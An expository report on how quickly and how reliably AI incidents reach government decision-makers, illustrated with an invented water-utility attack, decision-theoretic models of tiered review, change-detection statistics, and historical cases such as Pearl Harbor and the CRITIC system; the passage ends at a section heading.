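# Speed and Verification in Incident Reporting Chains: Lessons for Reporting AI Incidents to Governments

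## How an incident report travels from the scene to a decision-maker

Incident reporting means telling an authority that something has gone wrong, or nearly has, so that the authority can limit the damage or prevent a repeat. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have long had systems for this, but the European Union, California and New York have only recently passed laws that require AI companies to report certain serious failures to a public body. There is still no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused or could have caused harm. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss, and the flaw or condition behind an event is a hazard.

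An incident report seldom goes straight from a witness to the decision-maker, the official or body with the power to act on it. It usually passes through tiers, which are people, teams or organisations that receive the report and decide whether and how to pass it on. Each tier adds to the reporting delay, the time from the event to the moment the decision-maker learns of it. Each tier can also verify the report, which means checking whether the event happened, how serious it is and what caused it.

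### An invented case

In a fictional example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sells access to a model over the internet. At 22:00 on a Friday, a customer starts using the model to break into the control software of a regional water utility. The state's governor could order the utility to run its pumps by hand, but only after learning of the attack.

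| Who holds the report | Part of the delay | Added | Left out | Time (of which checking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Detection | A flag and a risk score | Everything outside the flagged conversation | 4 h 10 min (none) |
| Engineer on call | Recognition | A judgement that the flag is probably genuine | The customer's earlier activity | 8 h (40 min) |
| Security team | Internal escalation | The utility's name; evidence that commands reached real equipment | Raw conversation logs | 9 h (6 h) |
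| Lawyers and executives | Internal escalation | A view on whether the law requires a report; approval | Likely causes, weak points, recommendations | 19 h (2 h) |
| Agency's web portal | Transmission | A case number | Whatever the form has no field for | 1 h (none) |
| Agency's duty officer | Reading | The utility's own account, by telephone | Most technical detail | 20 h (3 h) |
| Governor | Reading | A decision | | 3 h (none) |

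Detection lasts until a system records a sign of the event, and recognition lasts until a person decides that the sign matters. Internal escalation brings the matter to someone who can approve a report. Transmission delivers the report to the recipient, and reading lasts until the recipient has opened and understood it. The governor learns of the break-in at 14:10 on Monday, a little over 64 hours after it began. People spent 11 hours and 40 minutes of that time checking information, less than a fifth of the total. Queues, a wrong address, work on the wording and the weekend took up the rest.

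### What happens at each tier

Developers screen their traffic in layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that read inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that re-examine what the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. An event that only the log review can detect enters the reporting chain late, however quickly people act afterwards.

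Some events never set off a monitor. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Most of the severe cases were slowdowns and failed deployments, and many of the services were still in development, so the 38.3% figure may not apply to the misuse of a model in 2026. The underlying difficulty probably still applies, since it is easier to detect automatically that a server has stopped responding than that an answer is wrong. Users often reported the bad answers in Microsoft's records.

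Monitors also produce false alarms, which are reports of incidents that did not happen or were not serious. At Microsoft, these made up 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents reported by monitors and 6.6% of those reported by people. The rate depends partly on the threshold engineers set. One monitor reported an incident when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A lower threshold would detect problems sooner but give engineers more false alarms to investigate.

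Eleven percent is mild by the standards of computer security, where the base rate (the share of all raw signals that come from real incidents) can be tiny. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If a million such alerts include 100 real ones, a filter that keeps 99% of the real alerts and discards 99% of the harmless ones leaves 99 real alerts and 9,999 harmless ones. An engineer who opens one of the remaining alerts has about a one in a hundred chance of looking at an attack. This partly explains why the flag in the invented case sat in a queue for most of the night.

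The opposite error is a real incident that never reaches the decision-maker, often because the person who saw it did not think it counted. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' own reporting systems for known cases of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Half were missing, in many cases because staff did not consider the event to be harm. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the sample was 266 events on which 154 hospitals answered surveys. More cases dropped out at the next tier. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 94 events and were required to report 15 of them to federal or state authorities, but reported only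 five. Fifteen is a small number to draw a rate from, but the hospitals already had the other ten on file, so better detection would not have got them reported.

Once an engineer judges a report credible, it has to reach the right team. At Microsoft, 14.3% of the generative-AI incidents that people reported had to be reassigned to another team, compared with 9.3% of those that automated monitors raised. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the monitors' tickets, which include the name of the failing service in the title.

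Lawyers mostly remove information from incident reports. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks on companies. About half of the 23 lawyers among them said they routinely told outside investigators not to write a final report, for fear that opponents in a lawsuit would obtain it. When lawyers did allow a report, they wanted only facts in it. One banned adjectives and adverbs, and several wanted no written recommendations. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether the text could call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also frequently refused to share written findings with regulators. An agency would most like to read the passages that lawyers cut. The interviews concerned forensic reports and American lawsuits, so an AI company's lawyers might behave differently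 when the company must notify a government by a deadline.

The agency's duty officer may know little about the system involved. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, an older training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists what the NRC's duty officer tries to learn from a caller: the event's significance for safety, the plant's present condition, and what could happen in the near term. Callers should avoid local jargon, because the officer has to brief management or start a response based on the call. Nuclear plants also have a direct channel that bypasses the usual tiers. Dedicated telephones link each control room to the NRC's operations centre, where staff are assigned to answer.

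### How much of the delay is checking

Public health officials have measured the delay at each stage of reporting separately for several years, but research on AI incidents has no comparable breakdown so far. The 7-1-7 target calls for a country to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete its early response within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied it to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median time to detect an event was six days, and the longest was 157. The median time from detection to notification was zero days and the longest was 24, so most of the wait in those countries came before anyone had a report to check.

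Thailand's figures are better on detection and show more about what slows notification. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, assessed 1,435 events. The median time was less than a day for both detection and notification, though 27% of notifications missed the one-day target. Staff recorded 234 obstacles at the notification stage, including 96 in coordination, 43 in data systems and 27 in laboratory work, the category closest to verification. These counts don't measure how long each obstacle delayed notification, and some of the coordination problems may have involved getting a result confirmed. Still, abolishing the laboratory check would have removed only about one in nine of the recorded obstacles.

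### Three questions that take different amounts of time

Confirming that an incident happened is usually the quickest part of verification, and may take only a look at a log or a call to the utility. Judging how bad it is takes more work, because the harm may occur where the reporter cannot see it. For example, a developer can see that its model produced instructions for an attack but have no way of knowing whether the utility's pumps stopped.

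"What caused it?" usually takes longest to answer. People can answer the first two questions mainly by observation, but to find the cause they have to rule out the many other explanations that fit the same symptom. Chen and colleagues give the example of strange output from a model, which can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. Engineers often act before they know which. Bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents in the study, but a change to the code resolved only 7.6%. Engineers preferred quicker remedies, such as going back to an earlier version.

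Reports from two American nuclear plants show that what happened in an incident can be clear long before its significance or cause. At 09:11 on 17 November 2025, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 07, 2026* (2026), staff at Sequoyah in Tennessee discovered that an open door had put the control room's emergency ventilation out of action. They shut the door two minutes later and notified the NRC at 16:05. On 6 January the plant withdrew the report because engineers had worked out that the door was open for less time than an accident would have needed to affect the control room. At Callaway in Missouri, backup water pumps started on false signals on 12 November. On 6 January, 55 days later, the plant identified an intermittent fault in a power supply as only "the most probable" cause. Neither plant was in a hurry by then, so these intervals are upper limits on the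 time the analysis needed.

### Triggers, clock starts and retractions

A trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable, and its wording determines what someone must establish before a report is required. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents and concluded that triggers requiring confirmed harm come too late for some dangers. If a model helps a user with a biological weapon, the developer sees the help but not the outcome. They prefer the approach of the World Health Organization's rules, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. They add that triggers applied to events one at a time can miss severe total harm when each event causes only modest harm, as with large numbers of sexual deepfakes.

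The clock start is the moment from which a reporting deadline runs. For an event that is already over, the NRC's clock starts at discovery. When a plant must advise state or local officials to shelter or evacuate the public, the clock starts when the plant declares a general emergency, the highest level, and the plant then has 15 minutes, according to NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*. The choice of clock start can determine whether a report is late. In the invented case, the company files its report at 15:10 on Sunday, which is 13 hours late if a 24-hour limit runs from the monitor's flag but four hours early if it runs from the moment the security team confirms the break-in.

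A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a report that turns out to be wrong or not reportable, like the one from Sequoyah. Under the NRC's manual, the plant need only telephone the operations centre and explain its reasons, and there is no set time limit. The manual also notes that shift staff who are unsure whether an event is reportable will generally report it, a habit that would be hard to keep up if withdrawal were burdensome or embarrassing.

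### Reports for action and reports for learning

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects two kinds of report, often about the same event. Plants telephone within one, four or eight hours when the regulator may have to act immediately or respond to public concern. The call has to come while there is still time to act, so it can give a rough idea of severity but not the cause. Plants then have 60 days to send a written report with root causes and corrective actions. Engineers use the written reports to study trends and spot the precursors of accidents, and could learn little from them without the causes.

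AI incident reporting is starting to adopt this division between early and final reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that first asks only for the likely cause and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. They suggest that details such as the number of users harmed could also wait for a follow-up. A first notice is a short early report of this kind, sent before the facts are settled.

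Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability, and find that one system rarely serves both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. The lawyers make their deletions with accountability in mind, but these can still weaken a report meant to prompt action if the duty officer receives only a document that lawyers wrote for a court.

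By 10:10 on Saturday, the engineer in the invented case believed that a customer was attacking a water utility. The engineer did not yet know whether any command had reached a pump, and most such flags turn out not to be serious. The governor read a fuller and better-supported account two days and four hours later. People who design reporting systems disagree about whether the governor should have heard the engineer's early belief first or waited for the fuller account, and therefore about how much anyone must know before passing a report up.

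## How to weigh the cost of delay against the value of checking

Whether the engineer in the invented case should have alerted the governor on Saturday morning depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the report is true, L the loss for each day that the decision-maker doesn't know about a real incident, d the number of days that checking takes, and C the cost of a false alarm. L and C must be in the same unit, such as hundreds of thousands of dollars. L includes only harm that the decision-maker could have prevented. At Sequoyah, staff shut the open door within two minutes, so L was close to zero before anyone could have made a phone call.

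### A rule for a single report

Suppose that checking would settle whether the report is true. Reporting immediately then costs C if the report is false and nothing if it is true, which averages out at (1 − p)C. Checking first costs Ld if the report is true and nothing if it is false, an average of pLd. The reporter should therefore report now when

pLd > (1 − p)C.

Suppose a report has a one in ten chance of being true, checking it takes two days, and a false alarm costs 5. If each day of delay on a true report costs 50, waiting costs 0.1 × 50 × 2 = 10 on average and reporting now costs 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the reporter should report now. If each day costs only 1, waiting costs 0.2 on average, so the reporter should check first. The report is probably false in both cases, and the decision depends on how much the delay would cost if it were true.

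Equivalently, the rule is to report now when p is above a threshold of C/(C + Ld). The threshold is about 5% when L is 50 and 71% when L is 1. Doctors use a rule of this form to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

In the rule, d is the whole wait, including time in queues. In the invented case, the engineer's warning took another 52 hours to reach the governor, and people spent only 11 of those hours checking it. With L at 50 and C at 5, a 52-hour wait justifies going straight to the governor with any report that has more than a 4.4% chance of being true. If the same checks had run back to back, the wait would have been 11 hours and the threshold 18%. Bypassing a chain is therefore easier to justify when the chain is slow, and an agency that wants better-checked reports can get them partly by shortening the queues.

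Some signals are too unlikely to be real to justify even a check. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only in between. For incident reports, the lower threshold depends on the staff time a check uses and the loss from an incident that nobody ever reports. If a check uses staff time worth 0.5 and a missed incident causes a loss of 1,500 (thirty days at 50 a day), a two-day check is worthwhile only if the signal has at least a 1 in 2,800 chance of being real. The raw alerts in the large security operation described earlier, of which about 1 in 10,000 came from a real attack, would fall below that threshold.

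Few checks establish for certain whether a report is true. Suppose a check wrongly dismisses 10% of true reports and lets through 30% of false ones. In the earlier case where L is 1, which favoured checking by a wide margin, the benefit of checking first falls from 4.5 to 3.15. If a missed incident costs 30, the average cost of checking first rises from 0.2 to 0.48, so checking first is still clearly better. If a missed incident costs 300, the average cost rises to 3.18, slightly more than the benefit, so the reporter should report at once.

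### What several tiers do to a stream of reports

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers affects an organisation's errors. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one unit can approve it. Their subject was investment, but the comparison can also be applied to incident reports, with real incidents in place of good projects and false alarms in place of bad ones.

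The table compares five arrangements for handling 1,000 hypothetical signals, of which 50 are real. Each tier takes a day to check a signal and passes it on with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is false. The totals in the last two columns combine the losses from missed incidents, false alarms and delay, but exclude staff time. A false alarm counts as a loss of 5, and a missed incident as thirty days' loss.

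| Arrangement | Real signals passed | False signals passed | Reviews needed | Average days to pass a real signal | Total loss if L = 50 | Total loss if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| One tier | 45 | 285 | 1,000 | 1 | 11,200 | 1,620 |
| Three in series, all must pass it | 36 | 26 | 1,456 | 3 | 25,900 | 644 |
| Three in turn, any one can pass it | 50 | 624 | 2,136 | 1.1 | 5,960 | 3,180 |
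| Three at once, two must pass it | 49 | 205 | 3,000 | 1 | 5,560 | 1,120 |

Three tiers of checks in series filter out most false signals, as their defenders hope. They raise the share of signals that are real from 5% at the start to 59% at the top. But they also miss 14 real incidents and delay the rest by three days. If any one of the three tiers can send a signal up, almost every real signal gets through, but so do 624 false ones.

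In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz reduce the choice of how to arrange two reviewers to what should happen when they disagree. If the organisation would go ahead on a split verdict, there is no point in requiring both to approve. In the example, two tiers would disagree about 9 real signals and 399 false ones. Sending all of these up is worthwhile only if the benefit of reporting a real incident is more than 44 times the harm of a false alarm.

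The ranking reverses between the two daily losses (L). Having no tiers costs least at L = 50, and having three in series costs least at L = 1. The two-of-three committee comes second in both cases, so it is a sensible choice for an organisation that cannot tell which daily loss applies to it. The committee would come first at L = 50 if a flood of 950 false alarms doubled the cost of each one.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, find that the cost of delay is smallest in a committee, whose members all review at once, and largest in a hierarchy. But a committee needs the most reviews, because every member looks at every case. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), mixed structures can achieve combinations of errors that no pure hierarchy or polyarchy can, but they also have to consult more people.

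Sah and Stiglitz also show that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls as the share of good projects rises. A company might therefore need several tiers of review for raw alerts but very few for reports an engineer has already found credible. In the invented case, most of the tiers came after the engineer.

### Tiers that make the same mistakes

The figures for three tiers are correct only if each tier's errors are independent of the others'. That is unlikely when a security team, a lawyer and an executive all work from one engineer's summary. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, three tiers in series pass the same 45 real and 285 false signals as one tier, but take three days instead of one.

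Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models that judged whether claims, solutions and computer programs were correct. On a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors), openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from a single model had a median of 1.00, so asking the same model three times was hardly better than asking it once.

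With 0.6 in their formula, three tiers in series would pass about 115 false signals out of the 1,000 instead of 26, along with about 40 real ones. Only about a quarter of the reports reaching the top would be real. I know of no reason to expect exactly 0.6 from human reviewers, who differ from language models in training and in what they can look up.

Checking with an independent source is usually more useful than having another person read the same file. In the invented case, the duty officer called the utility and got evidence that no earlier tier had.

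### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A chain with a fixed number of tiers gives an obvious emergency as many reviews as a doubtful one. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed letting the evidence determine when to stop checking. After each observation, the investigator estimates how much more likely that observation would be if the report were true than if it were false, and multiplies a running score by this ratio. The investigator accepts the report if the score reaches an upper limit, rejects it if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps checking.

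In the 1,000-signal example, a tier is three times as likely to approve a real signal as a false one (0.9 against 0.3), so each approval triples the total. A rejection divides it by seven. Setting the upper limit at 10 means that at most 10% of false signals get through, and three approvals in a row are enough to reach that limit. Lowering the maximum share to 1% takes five approvals in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes seven. Each further tenfold reduction takes about two more.

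Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) note that the proof requires observations that are independent and follow the same distribution, in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Reports from a chain of colleagues seldom meet that condition. The practical lesson still holds, so if the utility confirms by telephone that its pumps have stopped, the report should go up the chain then, even if some reviews are unfinished.

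Reviewers can reassess a case in a few rounds instead of after every new fact. Lorden showed in 1983 that a statistical test with at most three rounds can be almost as efficient as continuous reassessment when the permitted error rates are very small. The organisation has to choose the size of each round carefully, and most cases end before the last one. A reporting chain could imitate this by reserving its final review for cases that earlier reviews left in doubt.

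### Watching for a change

Wald's test is for judging a particular report. Monitoring is harder because it runs continuously and operators don't know when, or whether, an attack will start. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

E. S. Page proposed the standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. The monitor keeps a score that rises with each observation that looks like an attack and falls with each one that looks normal, but never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Weak signs can therefore add up to an alarm, and a long quiet period cannot push the score so low that it hides the start of an attack.

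*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes two ways of defining the best method for detecting a change. Albert Shiryaev treated the moment of change as random, with known probabilities, and found the rule that minimises the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. In 1971, Lorden assumed nothing about when the change would come. He set a minimum average time between false alarms and looked for the shortest worst-case delay. He showed that Page's method comes close to this minimum delay when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that the method is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard.

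Lorden's result also gives the price of avoiding false alarms. The delay is roughly

ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average time between false alarms and D is the average amount of evidence that each observation provides once the change has happened. Suppose that an attack produces 0.5 units of evidence an hour. A monitor that raises a false alarm every 100 hours, or about every four days, will take about 9 hours to detect it. Allowing one false alarm every 10,000 hours, or about every fourteen months, raises the delay only to 18 hours. False alarms become a hundred times rarer, and the delay doubles.

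This is a good argument for checking, but only while new evidence keeps arriving. Halving D doubles every delay, and if D is zero, waiting doesn't help. For example, leaving a report in a lawyer's inbox over a weekend produces no new evidence.

Real detectors can also fall far short of the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the formula to language models that start making things up mid-answer. With one false alarm allowed for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the text.

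The logarithmic relationship applies to changes that somebody anticipated, but operators of an AI monitor have to choose what to measure before they know what will go wrong. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a poorly matched measure may have almost no power to detect a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline for normal behavior may be inadequate once AI agents learn, drift or face users who adapt to them.

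### Whose losses, and how large

Sah and Stiglitz explicitly set incentives aside and assume that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing. A company that reports an AI incident may bear the whole cost of a false alarm, in embarrassment and legal fees, but little of the harm from delay. Suppose that L is 50 for the public and the company bears a tenth of that. With p at 0.1, d at 2 and C at 5, the company's expected loss is 1 if it waits and 4.5 if it reports immediately. The company will check first, although the public would be better off with an immediate report. To change that decision, a penalty for late reporting would have to exceed 35, seven times the cost of a false alarm, because the company would pay it only if the incident turned out to be real.

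The opposite bias is also possible. An engineer who would be blamed for a missed attack but not for a false alarm has reason to pass every report up. Tiers can also change a report's contents, which these models leave out because they treat each tier's judgement as a yes-or-no decision about whether to pass the report on.

Nobody knows L precisely while an incident is under way, but often nobody needs to. In the first example the break-even value is 22.5, so the reporter only has to judge whether a day's delay would cause more than four and a half times the loss from a false alarm. Li and Hai similarly recommend that committees uncertain about their losses look for a voting threshold that remains the best choice across the plausible range. In their tests, fitting the threshold to the losses from the two kinds of error accounted for 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing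 for shared errors accounted for the rest. Reporters may therefore do better to estimate the losses roughly before refining the statistics.

Rare disasters make L hard to estimate, even roughly. If each day of delay does 1 unit of harm in 99 incidents out of 100 and 5,000 units in the hundredth, the average is about 51 units a day, and the rule favours immediate reporting. A reporter who set L at 1, the figure for a typical incident, would check first. But the average depends almost entirely on the guess about the hundredth incident, so a reporter who imagines a large enough disaster can justify reporting anything. Officials could limit this by naming in advance the kinds of incident for which reporters should assume a high L.

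### Making a false alarm cheaper

Officials have more control over C, the harm from a false alarm, than over the other quantities. Much of that harm comes from what people do in response, such as switching a utility to manual operation or issuing a public warning. A company could send a first notice that requires no action yet. If the notice turned out to be wrong, the duty officer would lose a few minutes and the company would have to telephone to withdraw it.

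Suppose this reduces C from 5 to 0.1. When L is 1, the average cost of a false alarm falls from 4.5 to 0.09. This is less than the 0.2 cost of waiting, so the reporter should now send the notice immediately. The threshold for doing so falls from a 71% chance that the report is true to about 5%. Across the 1,000 signals, notices about all 950 false ones would cost 95 in total, compared with 128 for the 26 full false alarms that survive three tiers in series.

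A notice that commits nobody to action also prevents less harm than a report that people act on. It is useful because it lets the duty officer prepare by finding the right contact at the utility, asking whether anything looks wrong, and making sure the governor can be reached. In the example, these steps would have to prevent at least 45% of the loss from a two-day delay for the notice to be worth sending. That is plausible if the officer calls the utility on Saturday morning, but much less so if nobody reads the notice in a web portal until Monday.

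## The case for reporting first and checking later

People who favour reporting first argue that a company can withdraw a false report the next day but cannot recover the two days lost by holding back a true one from Saturday to Monday. They add that the sender is often badly placed to check. In the invented case, the engineer could not see the utility's pumps, while the agency's duty officer learned about them with a telephone call. If the engineer had telephoned the officer at 10:10 on Saturday, and the officer's checks and the relay to the governor had still taken three hours each, the governor would have known at 16:10 that day, 46 hours sooner.

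### Two warnings at Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii at about 07:55 on 7 December 1941. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, according to *Navy Action Reports Tell the Story of Pearl Harbor Attack* (Lockwood, 2014). Earlier that morning, American forces had detected a submarine near the harbour entrance and, separately, a large group of aircraft on radar. The submarine times below come mainly from the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Report of Japanese Raid on Pearl Harbor, 7 December, 1941* (1942), and the radar times from the findings of a presidential commission, which the U.S. Senate (1942) published.

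| Time | What happened | What the people who knew did next |
|---|---|---|
| 03:50 | The minesweeper Condor sights a periscope and signals the destroyer Ward at 03:57 | Ward searches; neither ship tells anyone ashore |
| 06:37 | Ward sights a submarine | Ward attacks at 06:40 and radios a report at 06:45 |
| 07:02 | The Opana radar station detects aircraft about 130 miles away | The operators telephone the Army's information centre at 07:20 |
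| 07:12 | The naval district receives Ward's report | It sends out a destroyer, tries to verify the report and telephones the fleet |
| 07:20 | An Army lieutenant hears about the aircraft | He assumes they are friendly and tells nobody |
| 07:20 | The fleet's duty officer hears about the submarine | No alert goes out |
| 07:55 | The attack begins | |

Other records differ by a few minutes. Ward's own account, the U.S. Navy's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), also puts the radio message at 06:45, but the ship's captain later testified that he sent two messages, the second at 06:53. A later Navy Court of Inquiry put the radar operators' call at 07:15.

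Outerbridge, Ward's captain, testified in *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941* that he searched to the west for about an hour before asking Condor for more detail. Condor's crew replied that the submarine had been heading for the harbour entrance, so Ward had been looking in the wrong direction. Outerbridge still did not report the sighting because Condor had not reported it either, and he took this as a sign that its crew doubted what they had seen. The naval district therefore heard nothing about submarines for more than three hours after the first sighting.

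Ward's crew dealt with the second sighting much faster. The fleet's commander, Admiral Kimmel, had ordered ships to attack any unidentified submarine in the area, so Outerbridge did not need to ask permission and attacked three minutes after the sighting. His first message mentioned only depth charges. He worried that people ashore would think he had bombed a whale, so he sent another saying that the ship had also fired its guns, which meant the target had been on the surface. This detail needed no further checking and made the report much easier to believe.

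According to the U.S. Pacific Fleet, officers at the naval district ordered the anti-submarine net across the harbour entrance to be closed while they were still trying to verify Ward's message. But the commission found that the net stayed open until 08:40, and that nobody issued an alert based on the report.

The lieutenant at the information centre, Kermit Tyler, had worked there only once before and had not been trained for the job. He had heard indirectly that American bombers were on their way from California. The U.S. Congress's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack* records his recollection that he thought about the call for a moment and then told the operator not to worry. He could hardly have checked the report, because the centre had no means of tracking aircraft near the island or telling friendly ones from hostile ones, as the Navy Court of Inquiry found. Supporters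 of reporting first could base much of their case on this call, because there is no benefit in holding back a report at a level that cannot verify it.

The two warnings were also never combined. At about 07:20 a naval officer was hearing about a submarine and an Army officer was hearing about aircraft, and neither knew about the other's report. The Navy had not yet assigned officers to the Army's centre. Anyone with both reports would have had more reason to take each seriously.

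An alert at 07:20 would have given the fleet 35 minutes' warning. Crews later estimated they needed four to seven minutes to man all their anti-aircraft guns and open fire, so they could have been ready and could have closed more watertight doors. The alert would have helped the Army's aircraft less, because they were on four hours' notice and their commander had them parked close together to guard against sabotage.

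Investigators disagreed about how much readiness would have helped. The presidential commission concluded that the forces in Hawaii could have defeated a surprise air attack or greatly reduced its effect, but only if commanders had prepared in time, which meant days earlier. The Navy's court thought greater readiness would have added little to the ships' defence. Even if the commission was right, half an hour's warning could have made up for only part of the missing preparation.

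### Judging the warnings without hindsight

Unlike readers of the table, the officers at the naval district did not know what would happen at 07:55. They knew that they had received several submarine reports during the previous year, all of them false. This one was true, but it reported only a submarine, and the Navy's court saw nothing in the presence of one submarine to suggest that an air attack was coming.

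On 27 November the Navy Department warned the fleet to expect a Japanese move within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. In January the American ambassador in Tokyo had passed on a rumour of a planned surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, but the Navy Department told the fleet that it did not believe the rumour. Although this rumour proved correct, a fair test of a rule that officials should act on such rumours would also have to count all the ones that came to nothing, and inquiries into disasters seldom collect those.

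False alarms also did harm. Commanders in Hawaii testified that stronger defensive measures would have forced them to cut back or stop training. The court argued that keeping aircrews awake and engines warm with no sign of an attack would have worn the crews out.

These points are a good defence of officers who did not order a full alert every time somebody saw a periscope, but they do little to justify silence. Outerbridge could have radioed the first sighting ashore as unconfirmed, and Tyler could have telephoned a superior. Either would have taken a few minutes of other people's time. In terms of the rule for a single report, the false submarine reports made p low, but passing on a message also took little time or effort, unlike a full alert.

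### Ten minutes to Washington

The US government later built a system for getting unconfirmed warnings to top officials quickly. *Did Anyone Tell the President*, a history by the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, traces the system to several failures in the 1950s. In October 1956, the day after Israel attacked Egypt, the NSA's director issued an alert that took seven hours to leave the agency's building. A year later, President Eisenhower learned of the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, 24 hours after it happened.

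Officials studied how urgent reports had travelled during a 1957 crisis between Turkey and Syria. According to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, urgent messages took nine and a half hours on average to get from the field to intelligence staff in Washington, and important items frequently took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. Many had been handled as routine.

The new system, CRITIC, started on 21 July 1958 with a target of about ten minutes. Officials drew up categories of critical information in advance. A field reporter who found something in one of these categories put the word CRITIC at the start of the message and sent it by the fastest available route. The message went to all the main intelligence agencies and two Air Force commands at once. Analysts in Washington still evaluated it before passing it to the White House, so CRITIC moved the check from the sender to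 the recipient.

Tidwell gives a reason for this that applies to many kinds of incident. Some signs of Soviet hostile intent were critical only in combination, and only people in Washington could see the whole pattern. Reporters in the field therefore had to send individual items as CRITIC messages, even though some would prove unimportant. A reporter who judged each item alone would have dismissed the signs that mattered only in combination.

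Within the first few months the average time fell from nine and a half hours to about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less. Relatively few messages met the ten-minute target. Some were far too long. One contained about 3,000 groups of characters, which would take at least half an hour to send at 100 words a minute. Tidwell recommended sending a series of short messages as a situation developed. Reporters also caused delays by adding addressees. One message for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not go to anyone else until he had got out of bed and authorised its release.

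Better equipment accounted for part of the improvement, and Tidwell does not say how many false alarms there were or show that a president acted differently because of a faster message. Much of the time saved must also have come from ending routine handling, which any system could do while keeping its checks. The ten-minute target did not cover the whole delay, because according to the NSA history, it began when someone recognised that information met the criteria. If Tyler had worked under the same rule, he could have set the radar report aside and the ten minutes would never have begun.

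The US armed forces use a related procedure, the OPREP-3 report, for serious incidents. The unit reports by voice, then sends a written message. A call also lets the recipient ask questions. Had Tyler called his superiors, they might have asked how many aircraft the radar had detected.

### Health rules that limit the time for checking

The International Health Regulations, which bind the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), give governments limited time to check before reporting. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. Like the company in the earlier example, a government may have a reason to delay, because it expects to lose trade and tourism if it announces an outbreak. But the WHO can also take reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, so a government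 can't stop the news simply by continuing to check.

Early notice does not guarantee an early decision. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, more than four months later. A faster report from Guinea could have brought the response forward, but it could not have removed that delay.

Results for the 7-1-7 target suggest that slow detection also limits what reporting first can achieve. In the five-country evaluation described earlier, most of the delay came before detection, so a rule to report first would have saved no time in a typical case. It could still have helped in the slowest cases, where notification took more than three weeks.

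### A 24-hour rule for AI incidents

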